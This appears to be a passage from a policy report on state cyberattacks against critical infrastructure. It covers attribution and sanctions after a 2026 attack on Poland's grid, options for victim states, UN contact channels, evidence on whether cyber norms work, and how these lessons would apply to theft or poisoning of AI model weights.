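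Experts at first disagreed about which hackers were responsible. On 23 January 2026 the security company ESET (2026) blamed Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, with "medium confidence", because the malware and methods resembled Sandworm's earlier work. A week later, CERT Polska pointed to a different group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, because the servers, routers and traffic patterns closely matched that group's. Investigators tie this group to the FSB, Russia's security service. If CERT Polska and these investigators are right, a government that acted on ESET's finding would have named the right country but the wrong agency.

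On 13 July the EU and the United Kingdom publicly blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The Polish team had published its technical findings 32 days after the attack, but the joint accusation came 196 days after it. In 2022 Albania took only about two months to make its accusation, though unlike Poland it did not have to coordinate with 26 other EU members.

The *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*, issued by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), accused Centre 16 of "disruptive sabotage operations against critical infrastructure" in Poland. It called on all states, including Russia, to follow the UN framework "and its norms". The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) more directly described the new sanctions as a response to actions that violated international law and established norms. Neither statement cited norm (f)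 or identified a particular legal rule.

Poland could have made a good case under norm (f) because the hackers intentionally damaged equipment at the farms. The plant is a harder case, since the norm doesn't mention attempts. If security software stopped someone from erasing an AI developer's weights, the developer's government would face the same difficulty, even if the attacker's purpose were obvious.

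The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, in what EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls its largest package of cyber sanctions. The British list had 24 names, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. These were the first cyber sanctions the EU and UK had imposed together. However, the intelligence officers they described were from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, not Centre 16. The other targets included criminals and ten people behind Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media company. The sanctions were therefore more a response to a broad pattern of Russian behaviour than a penalty for the attack on Poland.

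France said it would summon the Russian ambassador. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that on the same day, the United States and agencies from a dozen allied countries published technical advice about Centre 16's methods. Network operators could use the advice to secure their equipment whether or not they accepted the accusation. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out such attacks, and in June President Putin had called European accusations of sabotage baseless.

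### Choosing a response

A victim can act without waiting half a year for a joint accusation. The Council of the EU notes that some diplomatic measures need no attribution, and that governments can respond to unfriendly acts even when they are lawful. The main options differ in how much the victim must establish first.

| Response | Must the victim blame a state? | Must the attack be unlawful? | Possible use after an attack on AI |
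|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Only for an accusation, not an expression of concern | No | Put the theft of a model on record |
| Sanctions | No, they can target people and companies | No | Penalise a company that sells a product built on stolen weights |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Yes | Suspend a legal duty owed to the attacking state |
| Help to the victim | No | No | Lend computing power or test a suspect model |

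A protest takes little effort and can be quick, but a government that denies responsibility can easily ignore it. EU cyber sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and prohibit Europeans from providing funds to those sanctioned, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. They may have little effect on an intelligence officer who keeps no money in Europe and never travels there. A company hoping to sell an AI service to European customers has much more to lose, so sanctions may work better against commercial theft than against sabotage.

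Countermeasures are the hardest response to justify when weights are stolen, because the theft may not violate international law. They also cannot undo the theft. Even if the victim's government could lawfully break into a foreign server and delete the stolen model, the thief might have another copy on an offline drive. Countermeasures make more sense after sabotage, because pressure might persuade the attacker to stop.

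Help is often the most useful response in the first few days after an attack. If hackers wiped the machines that ran a hospital's model, another government could arrange temporary computing power while engineers restored the model from a backup. If officials suspected that a model had a hidden trigger, a foreign laboratory could test it without first determining who had planted the trigger.

### Calling the right person

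States looking for help or an explanation can use the Global Points of Contact Directory, a UN list of diplomatic and technical officials governments nominated to handle messages about cyber incidents. Participation is voluntary. Ghana welcomed the directory at the Global Mechanism in July 2026 as a way to communicate quickly during incidents, according to the UN transcript.

Suppose a developer in Canada discovers that an intruder is copying its model's weights to a rented server in Brazil. The Canadian technical contact could send its Brazilian counterpart the server's address, the times of the transfers and digital fingerprints of the files. Brazil could then ask the hosting company to preserve its records and, if Brazilian law allows, block further transfers. The diplomatic contacts could make clear that Canada was asking for help, not accusing Brazil. If this happened within hours, part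 of the model might never leave the server.

The same network could carry a warning about a poisoned model. The developer's government could tell others which version was affected and how to replace it, without publishing the trigger. A small country may find this warning more useful than an accusation six months later.

The directory puts officials in touch but does not oblige anyone to reply, and the official who answers may be a ransomware specialist who knows nothing about model weights. ASEAN recommends templates for reporting incidents and exercises to test communication channels. Versions of both for AI incidents would help, especially if the exercises included developers and cloud companies, which would have most of the evidence.

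### Whether the existing norms have changed behaviour

The UN General Assembly endorsed the eleven norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, in an attack that ESET attributes to Sandworm. The shared date proves little by itself, but attacks on critical infrastructure have continued ever since.

There is no agreed worldwide count of state-linked attacks on critical infrastructure since 2015, and the available figures measure different things:

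- Mraz, Persi Paoli and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, cite reports of more than 420 million attacks on critical infrastructure in a year, a rise of 30%. The figure includes attacks by criminals and other private hackers.
- In Britain, officials believe hostile states were linked to around 75% of incidents involving critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026, according to the magazine Holyrood.
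- Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, counted 87 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in EU countries in 2025, down from 115 in 2024. Many had no identified culprit.

The European fall is not good evidence that the norms are working. Operations against all kinds of EU targets rose steadily from 2020 to 2024 and fell in 2025, but the number of victims rose that year from 357 to 388. One attack on a digital supplier can now affect many of its customers. Rottinger and colleagues also found that more than 69% of operations attributed to actors of Russian origin included disruption, up from 55%. In April 2025, for instance, Russian-linked hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours.

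Pawlak and Géry concluded in 2024 that the norms had a negligible effect on attacks, and these figures give little reason to disagree. But the figures cannot settle the question, because governments rarely announce a decision not to attack a target such as a hospital, and so nobody knows how many attacks states would have carried out without the norms.

The norms' effect on defence is easier to see. In *A UN Effect?*, Pawlak (2026) identified 55 EU measures that match the norms, such as laws on protecting infrastructure and procedures for cooperation. He found that the EU had put positive duties into practice more readily than prohibitions, which are also harder to observe. But few of the measures mention the norms, so the EU might have adopted many of them anyway. Only a handful of governments, including Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom, have published statements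 linking their own measures to particular norms.

Supporters reply that the norms give states a shared standard for calling out a breach. The Polish case supports this to some extent. A week after the joint accusation, Romania raised the case at the Global Mechanism, in front of delegations that had all endorsed the same norms. Russia could deny the facts, but it could hardly argue that sabotaging another country's heating was acceptable. This makes it easier to assemble a coalition, which can impose heavier consequences on the attacker. So far, there is only weak evidence that those consequences are enough to prevent further attacks.

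A new norm on AI would be even harder to evaluate at first. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, so the first few reports would look like a sudden rise in violations, even if developers had only become better at detecting thefts. Governments should therefore start collecting confidential reports before they adopt a norm, and record both when each attack began and when it was discovered.

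### What companies can promise

Companies cannot adopt a UN norm, but they control much of what would make one work. The Geneva Manual, first published in 2023 by a Swiss-backed dialogue among companies, researchers and civil society groups, describes how these groups can help carry out norms (i) and (j), on secure supply chains and the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. An AI developer could do the same by giving researchers a safe way to report hidden triggers in its models and by signing its model files so that users can detect later changes.

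UNIDIR is working with the UN human rights office on a framework of responsible industry behaviour for AI in the military domain. Companies and governments would write the voluntary guidelines together, drawing on international law. The guidelines are more relevant to a cloud company that runs a targeting model than to a developer whose weights have been stolen. Cloud companies could usefully commit to keeping military work out of buildings that serve hospitals, and to telling host governments when they cannot.

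For theft and tampering, the most valuable promises would be to keep the necessary records long enough, report confirmed incidents even when nobody has been hurt, and let independent specialists examine the evidence. Developers should also promise not to break into foreign computers to retrieve or delete stolen weights. Doing so could destroy evidence or disrupt service for the server's other customers, and the foreign government might mistake it for an attack by the developer's state.

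Voluntary promises are easy to abandon when they become burdensome. SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover how they protect unreleased weights. It also forbids them to lie about whether they comply, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The regulator can then check promises written into these frameworks. Customers can ask for more in their contracts. For example, a hospital that depends on a model has good reason to insist on a prompt warning if someone tampers with it.
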